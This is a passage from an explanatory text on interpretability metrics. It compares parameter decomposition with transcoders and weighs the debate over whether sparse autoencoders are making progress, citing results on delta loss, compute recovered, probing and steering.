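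Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parameter decomposition with both kinds. They replaced all four MLPs of their small language model at once and measured the delta loss. Parameter decomposition did better at every level of sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per MLP or active parameters.

But they had trained the decomposition to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to minimise squared error at each layer. As they acknowledge, a test based on the output favours the method trained to preserve it. So they trained new transcoders on KL divergence too. Some received the original model's activations at every layer (clean inputs). Others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders (altered inputs). They tested every version with both kinds of input.

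| Method | Delta loss, clean inputs (nats) | Delta loss, altered inputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Parameter decomposition no longer has a general lead. Transcoders can match or beat it in the setting they were trained for but fail badly in the other, while parameter decomposition does about equally well in both. Converting these losses to compute would not change the ranking, since all the methods replace the same parts of the same model.

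Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. The failures support this, because an accurate copy of an MLP should work whether or not its input contains errors, within reason. But the decomposition had an advantage, because it was trained with random and adversarial masks that cover something like both situations. Transcoders trained on a mixture of clean and altered inputs might have been steadier too.

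Neither per-layer transcoders nor parameter decomposition does better on every other measure of quality. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared a small dictionary with one eight times as large, 57% of the small per-layer transcoder's latents had more than one close match in the large one, which suggests that the larger dictionary had split them up. The figure for parameter decomposition was 2.7%. But per-layer transcoders trained on squared error were more consistent across random seeds. The average similarity of their best matches was 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the vectors in the parameter decomposition. Transcoders trained on the output scored 0.35 to 0.44, so the training objective accounts for much of that difference.

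### The dispute over progress

People who disagree about whether interpretability research is going well often use different metrics. In a 2024 forum discussion, one researcher offered to bet that mild tweaks to SAEs would not produce short, human-understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. The researcher also gave ambitious bottom-up interpretability about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research.

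How hard the bet is to win depends on the metric. In the running example, 75% of the compute corresponds to a delta loss of 0.014 nats, a seventh of dictionary B's. That is a loss recovered of 99.87%, compared with 99.1% for B. If the bet had been about recovering 75% of the loss, every dictionary in the first table would have met the target easily.

It also matters where the SAE is spliced into the model. At some attention outputs, an SAE would easily score well, but so would ablating the output altogether. The test only makes sense at sites the model depends on, or with a score that takes ablation into account.

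The evidence so far seems to favour the sceptic. Fine-tuning on the output would take dictionary B from 16% to between 22% and 38%. Chen and colleagues got some delta losses down to 0.01 nats, which would be 81% in the running example, but they did it by adapting the model to the SAE. Parameter decomposition is much more than a mild tweak, and it recovers 11.8% using only the pieces it marks as needed. None of this shows that 75% is impossible, nor did the sceptic claim it was.

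Someone who disagreed replied that SAEs were still the best method available for this purpose, and that researchers often learn something about a network from imperfect tools. That is a reasonable defence of using SAEs, but it doesn't conflict with the prediction about compute.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more pessimistic for another reason. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from the training examples. Linear probes trained directly on the activations did better. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being.

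That argument rests on task performance against a baseline, and none of the four fidelity metrics would overturn it. A linear probe can use everything in the original activation, while a classifier built on latents can only use what the SAE has kept. Better reconstruction would reduce this disadvantage. But to outperform the probe, the latents would have to help the classifier generalise, which variance explained and compute recovered don't measure.

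Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a wider study of probing. SAEs at first looked promising for jobs such as finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs got similar results. The researchers became more negative about SAEs even though the fidelity metrics had improved. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, they report that newer SAEs have lower reconstruction error and spliced loss at the same sparsity, but that reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

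One comment on the post argues that these results don't matter much to someone who only wants to discover features they didn't know to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't suggest the concept itself. This is a good point, but it means that SAEs need a test of discovery, which probing accuracy doesn't measure. The commenter still considered the results bad news because they had hoped SAEs would be useful more broadly.

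Simple baselines don't always beat SAEs, though. AxBench, a benchmark for steering (changing a model's activations to change what it writes), found that even simple methods did better than SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions a later paper that reported the opposite result in response. Both studies judged SAEs by how well they steer, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

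Most of the usual charts show steady progress. Newer SAE designs beat basic ReLU SAEs on loss recovered, and wider dictionaries keep improving both loss recovered and label scores. These are real gains in reconstruction and labelling, but the same SAEs can still recover little compute or perform worse than a linear probe.

Interventions also provide some evidence of progress. Shi and colleagues describe a study of how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Explaining half of this behaviour took about 1,500 neurons, whereas circuits of about 100 SAE latents explained most of it, which is a big improvement for anyone trying to read a circuit.

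However, those circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as extra components, and removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some transcoder methods add back all the error on a given prompt, so that the replacement matches the original model exactly. This guarantees a perfect score however little the latents explain, so the score can be evidence of progress only if the researchers also report how much the error terms contribute to the model's output.
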